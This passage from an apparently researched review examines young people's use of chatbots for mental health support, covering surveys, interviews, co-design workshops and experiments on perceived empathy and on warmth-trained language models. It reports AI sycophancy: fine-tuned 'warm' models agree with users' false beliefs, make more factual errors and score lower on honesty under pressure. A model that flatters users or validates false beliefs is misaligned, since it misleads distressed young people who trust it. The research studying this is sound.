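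McBain and colleagues caution that users may find a chatbot's advice helpful because it is sycophantic rather than because it is good, and they did not try to measure its quality. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) quotes one young user: "It didn't challenge me. It just tells me what I want to hear." That user had taken part in a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 by the research company Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity. Among those who sought support from AI, 69% used general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT or Claude.

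In the English survey, students who had harmed themselves were about as likely as other users to call the support helpful, but they had about twice the odds of wanting additional support. Chatbots may have helped these students as much as they helped other users while leaving a larger need unmet, or they may have missed things that the students had no way of noticing. The ratings are compatible with both explanations, and only the transcripts could show which is right.

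Surveys can't include young people who have died and are unlikely to reach those in hospital or in the middle of a crisis, who are some of the people who matter most for safety. In RAND's second survey, 58.4% of those invited took part. In Pew's, 449 of 2,067 eligible parents refused to let the researchers contact their child. About a quarter of the English students who agreed to take part never reached the question about AI.

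Young people who tried a chatbot and gave up are harder to identify. RAND asked about any past use, so its figures should include some of them, but they are grouped with all other users. Teenagers who stopped because of a frightening reply are also counted together with those who stopped because their lives improved. Since serious failures are too rare to move an average much, interviews with the 74 English students who called the support unhelpful might reveal more about safety than a few thousand more ratings would.

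### What young people describe in interviews

Interviews give a better idea of what young people mean by a word like "helpful". *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), from the youth mental health organisation Hopelab, draws on interviews with 30 Americans aged 14 to 22, conducted that spring. Some were firmly against using AI for emotional support, and others used it regularly. The report is organised around reasons for using AI, so it gives less space to the opponents.

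Several interviewees valued a chatbot because it would not judge them, and one teenage girl therefore asked it questions about her body. Others did not want to burden friends who had troubles of their own. One began using ChatGPT after a friend who had just been through a break-up could no longer bear to hear about relationship problems. Availability also mattered. A young woman who asked for help with stress at four in the morning received a grounding exercise, which directs attention to what a person can see, hear and touch. This widely used technique was reasonable advice, and it would have helped her even if the reply had been cold.

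Other accounts come closer to the ELIZA effect. A young man who preferred ChatGPT to therapy said that it replied as if it had been through the same experience, and added that "it knows what you want to hear". He meant this as praise, but a critic of sycophancy could say the same thing as a complaint. His "as if" suggests that, like Weizenbaum's secretary, he knew he was talking to a program and responded to it anyway. Hopelab also cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media. Among young people who had discussed social and emotional problems with AI, one in four sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people did.

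Some young people like the advice without perceiving care in it. One young woman said that ChatGPT "doesn't have the humanly affection part of it" but praised its knowledge of coping methods. Her high opinion would look the same as the young man's on a helpfulness scale, even though they valued different things. A questionnaire that covers only whether a chatbot helped therefore doesn't measure perceived empathy.

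Interviewees also identified risks on their own. One teenage girl worried that someone who always has a chatbot to agree with them will see no reason to talk to people who might disagree. Another interviewee, used to instant replies, said, "I started to get really irritated when my friends wouldn't respond fast." These are first-hand descriptions of sycophancy and of something that could become emotional dependence. Some users can therefore detect such problems, but the interviews can't establish how many do, because users who haven't noticed a problem can't report it. Hopelab cites another survey, by the Rithm Project, in which nearly half of the teenagers who used chatbots for emotional support did so more often than they turned to people in their lives.

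Users can't easily judge how private a chatbot is. One interviewee, who described having severe trust issues, felt safe because a ChatGPT log can be deleted and is "exclusive to you". That feeling may have made it easier to talk about painful things, but nobody can tell from the tone of a conversation what data the company keeps.

Interviews of this kind also leave out what the chatbot said. One young man told the researchers that he had felt "really empty" one night, had no one to talk to, and went to ChatGPT. A clinician would want to know whether ChatGPT asked him about suicide, but Hopelab's account does not include the reply. Even if he had described the reply, he would have been relying on memory, and people remember being comforted more easily than they remember that a question was not asked.

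### The Mia workshops

In *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*, Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026) at the University of Sydney asked young people what a mental health chatbot should be like. They studied Mia (Mental health Intelligence Agent), a prototype that combines language models with a database of research, expert knowledge and clinical guidelines. Mia takes in a person's account of their difficulties, asks for missing information, and suggests treatments, self-care and services. The team first built it for professionals in youth mental health services and wanted to adapt it for clients to use themselves.

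Thirty-two people took part in nine online workshops between March and August 2025. Five workshops combined a live demonstration with discussion. In the other four, participants used Mia freely while thinking aloud, then discussed it, brainstormed and voted on ideas. In this method, called co-design, likely users help shape a product while it is still changing. The team revised Mia between workshops and showed the new versions to new participants, so the participants did not all judge the same version.

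Only 19 of the 32 participants gave demographic details. They were aged 18 to 30, with a mean age of 25. Fourteen had experienced mental health problems that affected their everyday lives, and ten were in treatment. The team recruited through its own research networks, including people from earlier projects. These participants probably knew more about mental health services than most users, which makes them good critics, but their views can't represent those of a 14-year-old using a companion app alone.

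The researchers analysed the transcripts using reflexive thematic analysis, in which they label passages and develop the labels into broader themes. The method relies on interpretation and does not produce a score. The four themes were "Humanising AI without dehumanising care", "I need to know what's under the hood", "Right tool, right place, right time?" and "Making it mine on safe ground".

The researchers used the first of these titles to describe a hope and a fear that ran through the discussions. Participants hoped that a chatbot could talk to them with something like human warmth, and feared that services would use it to replace clinicians. "Safe ground" likewise describes what participants demanded. Neither title means that the researchers found Mia to be humane or to provide safe ground.

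On warmth, participants asked for a supportive and personable tone, non-clinical language, and the ability to discuss suicide and death sensitively. They also expected an empathic chatbot to remember what they told it and describe their situation accurately. This complicates the distinction between perceived empathy and safety properties a little, because a tester can check memory and accuracy. If users mean accuracy when they call a chatbot empathic, their ratings may partly reflect how well it works, but only as far as they can recognise its mistakes.

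Participants doubted that Mia or any other chatbot could understand them. One said that their problems were more complex than the advice a chatbot might offer. Some tried to break Mia with difficult questions, vague or complicated descriptions of distress, and messages in languages other than English, and came away with their doubts confirmed. These attempts were sensible and developers could learn from them, but they were not a safety test, because the participants chose their own challenges and the researchers did not score Mia's replies against a standard.

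Participants wanted reasons to trust a chatbot other than a pleasant manner. They liked being able to see how Mia had interpreted their words, why it made a recommendation, and what research the recommendation relied on. According to Poulsen and colleagues, participants held chatbots to a higher standard than human clinicians, whose mistakes a good relationship can repair.

Most of the roles participants proposed for Mia were practical. It could help people find services, assess their needs, and explain treatments, which the researchers summed up as the role of a guide. A few participants also mentioned having somewhere informal to vent. But participants regarded friendship as inappropriate for a mental health chatbot because it would blur therapeutic boundaries. People in their mid-twenties who know what therapy is like may find it easier to distinguish a guide from a friend than younger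 teenagers, whose preferences researchers have tested experimentally.

Participants discussed safety separately from tone. They expected a chatbot to recognise both gradual decline and disclosures of an imminent plan of self-harm or violence, and to direct the person to professional or crisis support. Because this conflicted with their wish for privacy, they proposed that users control the conversation itself while clinicians see summaries of it, including any warning of risk. They also accepted that clinical standards, as well as users' preferences, should govern how risk detection works. These users wanted an empathic chatbot but did not treat empathy as a substitute for crisis detection.

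Poulsen and colleagues collected only workshop recordings and a demographic questionnaire, so they did not measure whether Mia can do any of this. They did not run risk scenarios, have clinicians grade the replies, collect numerical ratings of Mia's empathy, or follow participants to see how they fared, and each participant met a prototype at only one point in time. Neither the praise for Mia's manner in these workshops nor the participants' scepticism is therefore evidence of whether it would recognise a suicidal user. The results are closer to a specification that includes crisis detection, which developers can test before any young person has to depend on it.

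## Experiments on what makes a chatbot seem caring

Surveys and interviews can record that a chatbot seemed caring, but to find out why, researchers run experiments that change one thing and keep the rest as constant as possible. They have varied a chatbot's tone, what users hear about it beforehand, and whether readers know that a machine wrote the text. Each can change how much empathy or trust people report, even when the chatbot's handling of a crisis stays the same.

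### Why people respond socially to programs

Two theories that predate large language models explain why this might happen. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that the machine is a person. In one experiment, students worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Students who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different computer or a paper form, as though to spare its feelings. A chatbot that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation may get a better one for the same reason.

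In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that anthropomorphism depends on three factors. The first is knowledge. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret whatever behaves in a human-like way. The second is the wish to explain and predict what a thing will do. The third is the wish for company, so the psychologists predicted that lonely people would attribute more mind to things that respond to them.

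Nass's theory implies that almost everyone will respond socially to a fluent chatbot. Under the three-factor theory, some people will do so more than others, and the young people with the fewest friends may be among them. If so, the users who most need a safe chatbot are also those whose impressions of it depend most on their own needs.

### The same problem in two styles

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested the effect of tone on 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each taking part with a parent. All of them read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and kept them similar in length, at 175 and 179 words.

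In the relational style, the chatbot talks like a close friend. It tells the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", and later promises to support the student whatever happens. In the transparent style, the chatbot mentions once that AI has no feelings, never uses the word "I", and refers to what many students feel or what research has found. Both versions encourage the student to tell the group how it felt to be ignored, and in both the student decides to try the next day.

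The children rated each chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. The scores for human-likeness and liking each combined five questions, while closeness, helpfulness and trust had one question each.

| Children's average rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
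| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

According to the abstract, children found the two styles similarly helpful, a conclusion based on a p-value of 0.082, above the usual limit of 0.05. But the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was statistically significant (p = 0.015). Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the helpfulness gap would be about 4.5 times its standard error even if each child's two ratings were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 studies.

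In the paper's supplement, Kim and colleagues reran the analysis seven times, adding a different background variable each time. The difference in helpfulness was significant in four of the reruns, and trust lost its significance in the other three. A likely explanation is how the main analysis adjusted for characteristics such as age. Unless researchers first subtract the average age, a model of this kind can estimate the difference for an imaginary child aged zero, and that estimate is very uncertain. It is more plausible that children found the relational chatbot both more trustworthy and more helpful.

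Trust therefore rose although the guidance stayed much the same. Children learned nothing from either conversation about how the chatbot would respond to self-harm or what it would do with their secrets. The rise in helpfulness ratings also matters, because survey questions are often about help rather than care. Children apparently don't judge helpfulness by the advice alone, though they might reasonably count comfort as a form of help.

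The children in this experiment read about someone else's minor problem and did not chat themselves. A child who types about their own distress might respond more strongly to warmth, or might tire of hearing "I'm proud of you" repeatedly. Reading the conversations one after the other probably made the contrast more obvious than it would be to someone who uses only one chatbot. The trust question also did not specify what the children would trust the chatbot to do.

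The two conversations differ in content as well as style. In the relational version the student thanks the chatbot, while in the transparent version the student raises an extra worry and gets slightly more specific advice. With only one conversation per style, the experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effect of other features of these two texts. And because the transparent chatbot is rather stiff as well as candid about being a machine, the results don't show that candour reduces trust. The experiment did not include a chatbot that says it has no feelings but otherwise talks kindly.

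Adults who converse with a model don't always reward warmth. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) covers more than 2,000 exchanges by 115 people. Models that seemed to understand what users were thinking scored higher on every outcome, including trust. Models that seemed to share users' emotions scored higher on human-likeness and closeness, but friendliness without competence made a model seem less human and frustrated users. This gives users some protection against a chatbot that is pleasant and useless, but only when they notice the incompetence.

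### Which children preferred the relational chatbot

After reading both conversations, the children said which chatbot they would choose to talk to in real life, and the parents said which they would choose for their child. Of 253 children, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. Among 264 parents, the figures were 53.4%, 28.8% and 17.8%. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 children, almost a tenth of the sample.

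Part of the difference between children and parents may come from the questionnaire. The children's options were "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", but the parents' options were described as "the friendly 'best-friend' chatbot" and "the honest 'helper' chatbot". Few parents want to choose against honesty for their child, yet over half still preferred the best friend. A parent's approval is therefore a weak check on a child's enthusiasm, since the same manner appeals to both.

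Children who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have poorer relationships and more distress. On scales with a general-population mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, their family relationships averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9 among those who preferred the transparent chatbot. Their stress averaged 55.8 against 51.6, and their anxiety 51.3 against 44.9. Their peer relationships were worse than those of children who liked both chatbots equally, but not clearly worse than those of children who preferred the transparent one. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

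Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable children. The averages suggest instead that it appealed to most children, and that the least anxious were the most likely to resist it. An anxiety score of 51.3 is ordinary, whereas the 35 or so children who preferred the transparent chatbot were much calmer than average. The study also can't establish whether difficult relationships make children prefer a friendly chatbot, because the researchers measured both at the same time.

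The results give only modest support to the prediction about loneliness. The closest measure to loneliness, a scale of social isolation, produced one of the weakest results, with no significant difference between any two groups after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis also concerned which chatbot children preferred, while the three-factor theory predicts how much mind they attribute to it. Still, a designer who chooses a chatbot's manner by asking children what they like will probably choose the relational style, and will get the least input from the children who most need a different style.

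### Telling users what to expect

Researchers can change how caring a chatbot seems without changing its code. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in an experiment with adults, reported in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told one group that a mental health chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. The 310 participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

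About half of each group talked to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA. This made the study a modern form of the experiment that Weizenbaum outlined in 1966 but never ran. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' supplementary tables give the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| System and rating | Told caring | Told no motives | Told manipulative |
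|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: effective at mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA: effective at mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

With GPT-3, a single statement about the program's motives changed the empathy rating by more than a point. The caring description affected perceived empathy more than the manipulative one did, but the reverse was true for trust. Users who had been told that the chatbot cared even rated its advice almost a point higher. A company could therefore raise its app's ratings by advertising it as compassionate, without improving the app. Anyone comparing the ratings of two chatbots needs to know what users had been told about each.

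With ELIZA, the description made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Users in all three groups found it repetitive and often nonsensical, and the averages were so close to 1 that a description could hardly lower them. ELIZA hardly produced the effect named after it in 2023. Medical Xpress' *Can chatbots be therapists?* (2023) reports that users who expected a caring chatbot generally found ELIZA trustworthy, but an average rating of 1.83 out of 7 contradicts this. Expectations seem to affect ratings only when the program is good enough to be plausible and users can interpret its replies in more than one way.

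People were also less likely to believe the negative description. According to MIT News, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. The 88% figure must describe GPT-3 users alone, because the ratings in the supplement imply that only about one in ten ELIZA users thought ELIZA had caring motives. If a warning that a chatbot is actively trying to deceive people convinces fewer than half of them, milder warnings on a companion app are unlikely to convince many more.

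Pataranutaporn and colleagues also measured how positive the wording of each message was, and described a feedback loop in which users' beliefs affect how they write, and their writing affects how the model replies. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative. Among those who thought it cared, the chatbot's messages became only very slightly more positive and the users' messages did not change. This analysis grouped people by what they ended up believing, so some may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation went badly. If the loop is real, however, users with different expectations get different conversations from the same model, and a tester who plays only a friendly user will miss some of the model's behavior.

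*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a later experiment on how public messages about language models affect people's beliefs about them. Researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models have mental capacities such as intentions and memory. Young people who learned about chatbots from advertisements for AI friends may start with a similar belief.

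### When readers know that a machine wrote the text

People often rate supportive messages from a language model above those written by people. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), replies from three language models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for human replies. The models' replies tended to follow a template, so a writer can apparently score well by using a reliable formula.

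People usually rate a message as less empathic when they know an AI wrote it. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, who rated identical messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Participants also felt less empathy from a message if they suspected that its human author had used AI. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. This makes sense, because "I feel for you" is a claim about the writer, while "you could try talking to your teacher" is equally good advice from anyone. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that AI text gets higher empathy ratings than human text, but that readers rate any text as less empathic once they attribute it to AI. It also notes the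 paradox that people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate AI as more empathic.

The size of this penalty varies. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people relationship advice from humans and from GPT-4, labelled as human, as AI or not at all. In their first experiment, with 641 participants after exclusions, GPT-4's advice scored about half a point higher out of 5 for recognising the other person's feelings, whatever the label. The label had no significant effect, but in all eight comparisons the same set of texts scored slightly lower when labelled as AI than as human, by 0.14 points on average. A small penalty probably exists, but the study's strict significance threshold would have made it hard to confirm.

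The task may explain why Festor and colleagues found a smaller penalty than others did. Their participants judged advice to an imaginary friend, and the researchers had deliberately chosen texts that sounded human. In the work by Rubin and colleagues, as Festor and colleagues summarise it, people described an emotional experience of their own and waited for a reply. People who want care for themselves probably mind more about who is giving it than people who are rating a text.

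Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad (2026), in *AI aversion?*, studied readers closer in age to the young people who use chatbots for support. They recruited 667 people, excluded about a third for inadequate written replies, and analysed ratings by the remaining 440, who were Norwegians aged 17 to 21. Each participant read two real questions that young people had sent to ung.no, a government-funded advice website, along with one answer to each by a health professional and one by ChatGPT. A random half knew who had written the answers. Participants rated how far each answer would make the person asking "feel seen and heard", and whether it was relevant, clear and useful.

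Participants who did not know who wrote the answers rated ChatGPT higher on all four qualities. Those who did know rated the professionals higher for making the person feel seen and heard, and the other three ratings did not differ significantly. Knowing the author changed recommendations even more. Without names, 39% favoured ChatGPT's answers and 27% the professionals', compared with 24% and 46% with names. Every average rating stayed above 5 out of 7, so knowing the author made participants rate ChatGPT lower but did not make them reject it.

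Participants' written reasons show that knowing who wrote an answer affected more than how warm it seemed. When they did not know, 34% praised ChatGPT for concrete advice and 5% praised the professionals. When they did know, the figures were 22% and 16%, although the texts came from the same pool. Complaints that ChatGPT's answers were too general rose from 7% to 19%. Concreteness should be easy to judge from the text alone, so if knowing the author can change that judgement, it probably also affects how readers assess clinical quality.

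This experiment can't show which answers were better, because Brandtzaeg and colleagues did not assess their quality. They also excluded questions about suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse to avoid upsetting participants. Rules at ung.no prevent its professionals from recommending treatment, which may have made their answers seem less useful. The ChatGPT answers date from May 2023. Brandtzaeg and colleagues cite an earlier study by Young and colleagues in which young people preferred an adult mentor's reply on suicidal thoughts and an AI's reply on less sensitive topics. Young people may therefore be most sceptical of AI on topics where a mistake would do the most harm.

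Brandtzaeg and colleagues suggest that this scepticism could protect young people from relying too heavily on AI. That would help when a chatbot gives bad advice, but the same doubt could make a teenager ignore a sensible suggestion to call a helpline. A label showing who wrote a reply lowers the ratings of good and bad text alike, and it doesn't change how safe the reply is.

### Disclosure and privacy

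Perceived empathy could improve safety if it leads young people to reveal a danger they would otherwise hide. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on disclosure in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. They interviewed 21 American adults in the summer of 2025. All had used a chatbot for therapy or companionship, among other things, and had perceived empathy from it. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had described grief or trauma to one.

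Participants did not need to believe that the chatbot had feelings to confide in it. Most considered shared emotion and real concern essential to human empathy and absent from AI. They were encouraged to talk because the chatbot seemed to follow their situation, remembered details and gave useful replies. One participant found it easier to confide in a program because it had no "genuine empathy", so there was nobody to be embarrassed in front of. Another would have been less willing to discuss trauma with a chatbot that felt robotic. Cao and colleagues conclude that reminding users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to remove the privacy risk, which fits what Weizenbaum reported about his secretary.

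Interviews can't establish that empathy caused the extra disclosure, since people may perceive more empathy in the conversations where they have already revealed the most. Experiments that Cao and colleagues cite make a causal link more plausible. In one by Lee and colleagues, people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. None of these studies measured how many people at risk of suicide disclosed that risk or got help afterwards. The interview participants were also adults, and Cao and colleagues had selected them because they perceived empathy, so the share who opened up would probably be lower among users in general.

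Empathic wording can also backfire. Some participants felt manipulated when a chatbot sympathised with their frustration over its mistake but did not correct it, and one said this made them less open. As with friendliness and incompetence, people objected to the sympathy when they could see the failure it was covering.

Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy in these conversations. A few assumed that an empathic chatbot would guard their information better. One reasoned that the makers of an app designed for empathy would prioritize security, whereas ChatGPT might use conversations for training. That is a reasonable guess about a company's intentions, but a chatbot's tone can't confirm that its provider protects what people disclose.

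Cao and colleagues did not inspect any company's data practices, so their study can't show whether the guess was right. Participants wanted better evidence, including clear information about who can read a conversation, automatic deletion, and outside checks that deletion has happened. One contrasted chatbots with healthcare professionals, whom the law requires to keep patients' information safe. A teenager who tells a chatbot about self-harm because it seems to understand may be taking a useful first step towards help, but may also be creating a record that a stranger, advertiser or parent could later read.

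## Experiments that make a model warmer

Developers can make a chatbot sound more caring by training its language model on warmer replies. To test whether this also affects accuracy, several researchers have made warmer versions of existing models and compared their answers with the originals'. The warmer versions make more mistakes, but the researchers disagree about why. Separate experiments on advice have found that people can prefer the adviser that serves them worse.

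### How researchers made five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, selected 1,617 conversations from a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. The conversations contained 3,667 replies and were balanced across types of request such as factual questions, creative writing and advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. According to an earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, GPT-4o was also instructed to make the replies sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings.

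The researchers fine-tuned five existing models (trained them further) on the rewritten replies, a fairly small set of examples. The models were Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, all from 2024. The main comparisons are between each original model and its fine-tuned version after two passes through the examples.

To check that the new versions seemed warmer, the researchers used an automatic score and human raters. The score compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) later found that this score matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The score tended to be higher for short replies, and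 the warm models gave shorter answers than the originals. The human ratings are therefore much better evidence that the training worked.

### Where the warm models made more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. The fourth set has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, taken from the MASK benchmark. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. The marking was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if any part of it matched the right one.

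The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the question set. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjustment for model and question set, the average increase was 7.43 points. One sample answer from the warm Mistral-Small introduced the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina as an "intriguing piece of history" and included the claim that many believe he did.

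The researchers then added personal remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, for example by saying that nothing seemed to be going right, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. In another test, where the user stated a false belief such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', averaged over messages with and without personal remarks.

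These averages conceal large differences between models, which the tables in the 2025 version make visible.

| Increase in errors after warm training (percentage points) | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
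| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original versions of three models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so it would be wrong to tell parents that every warm chatbot becomes less accurate when a child is sad. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points describes the worst combinations of model and message, since the average increase in errors on plain questions was below 10 points. Results were most consistent when messages contained false beliefs, with every warm model's error rate at least 4 points higher than its original's. A distressed teenager is likely to state false beliefs, for instance that skipping meals is harmless or that nobody would miss them.

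### What stayed the same, and the cold models

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench. A company that checked only general ability and refusals would therefore have found little wrong with the warm model.

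The warm models gave shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but this explains little of the difference in errors. After accounting for length, warm training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples' style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

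This control is stronger than it first appears because, according to the 2025 version, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, the cold replies would probably have kept many of them, and the cold models should have become less accurate too. But the experiment had no neutral condition, so it can't fully distinguish harm caused by warmth from benefit caused by directness. Cold training made Llama-70b more accurate than it was originally, which suggests that a direct style helps some models.

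The researchers also tried using a system prompt with similar instructions to be warm, instead of training the model. The losses were smaller and less consistent. The warm prompt improved Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, but reduced it by 3.7 points when a sad user stated a false belief. This result may be more relevant to companion and therapy apps, many of which use system prompts to give a general-purpose model its personality.

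### A rival explanation

Shi and colleagues argue that the training data caused the losses. The donated ChatGPT conversations are mostly long exchanges with several turns, while the tests consist of single questions. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift. A model trained on one kind of text may get worse at the other, whatever its tone.

To test this, they rebuilt the collection on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about eight billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original ChatGPT replies, another on warm rewrites, and a third on "adaptive" rewrites, whose tone depended on the request. Adaptive replies were direct for facts and maths, firm when the user was mistaken, professional on medical and safety matters, and warm for emotional support.

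The versions with no change of tone also got worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama's score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 on GSM8K and from 0.74 to 0.65 on TruthfulQA. The DeepSeek model lost 0.27 on GSM8K and 0.14 on TriviaQA. On the four benchmarks that the two studies share, the warm versions did at least as well as the unchanged-tone versions in eight of twelve comparisons, and were never more than 0.04 worse. If warmth were the main cause of the lower scores, the warm versions should have done clearly worse.

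The researchers then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples closer to the tests, including maths, logic, medical questions, mental health questions and requests that call for a refusal. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers that were warm throughout and another that used the adaptive tones. Most of the damage disappeared, with the warm Llama losing only 0.01 on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. This is good evidence that well-chosen training data can prevent much of the harm, even when every reply is warm.

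### How well each explanation holds up

The mismatch explanation doesn't fit the cold models in the earlier study. They were trained on the same conversations and given the same tests, so a mismatch should have hurt them as well. The earlier warm models also kept their maths ability, while two of Shi and colleagues' three unchanged-tone models lost much of theirs. Heavier training may explain the difference. The newer models went through about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and their learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes a model, was twice that of the earlier open models. The newer study found a real kind of damage, but it may have played little part in the older results.

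The unchanged-tone control is imperfect because those models learned from ChatGPT's original replies, whereas the warm models learned from rewritten ones. Rewriting may improve a reply in ways unrelated to tone, which could hide harm caused by warmth. The newer study also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which may miss the problem. In the earlier study, warm models made more errors when they wrote free answers but mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice MMLU. The newer study tested sycophancy with questions of opinion in philosophy, politics and language research. It did not repeat the test with false factual beliefs, which had produced the earlier study's most consistent result.

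Some of the newer study's figures count against its title. The study's MASK score measures whether a model stays honest under pressure, for example when a user asks for an article proving the moon landing was a hoax.

| Honesty score on MASK | Before training | Conversations, tone unchanged | Conversations, warm | Conversations, adaptive | Matched examples, warm | Matched examples, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
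| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

After training on the matched examples, all three warm models were less honest than before, with Llama falling from 0.50 to 0.27. With 125 questions, that fall is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The warm version also scored below the adaptive version in all six comparisons in the table. Tone evidently matters even when the underlying requests are the same. But the adaptive replies differ in more than tone, because a firm reply to a mistaken user also trains the model to correct people.

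The same table gives reason for caution about MASK. Qwen's score doubled after training on ordinary conversations, and every result comes from a single training run, so it is hard to know how much the scores would have changed anyway. The matched examples also had no neutral version, and something else in them could have caused the fall in honesty.

A training mismatch cannot explain the effects of system prompts, because prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Shi and colleagues made the prompt for GPT-4o-mini warmer in four steps, and the model's maths score fell at every step, from 0.915 to 0.846. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics kept the score at 0.904. The warmest prompt raised Llama's maths score from 0.39 to 0.65 but halved its medical reasoning score. Warmth therefore has some effect of its own, though the direction depends on the model and the task. Shi and colleagues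 write in their abstract that warmth is "not the root cause", but when discussing the results they more reasonably blame both the data and the choice of tone.

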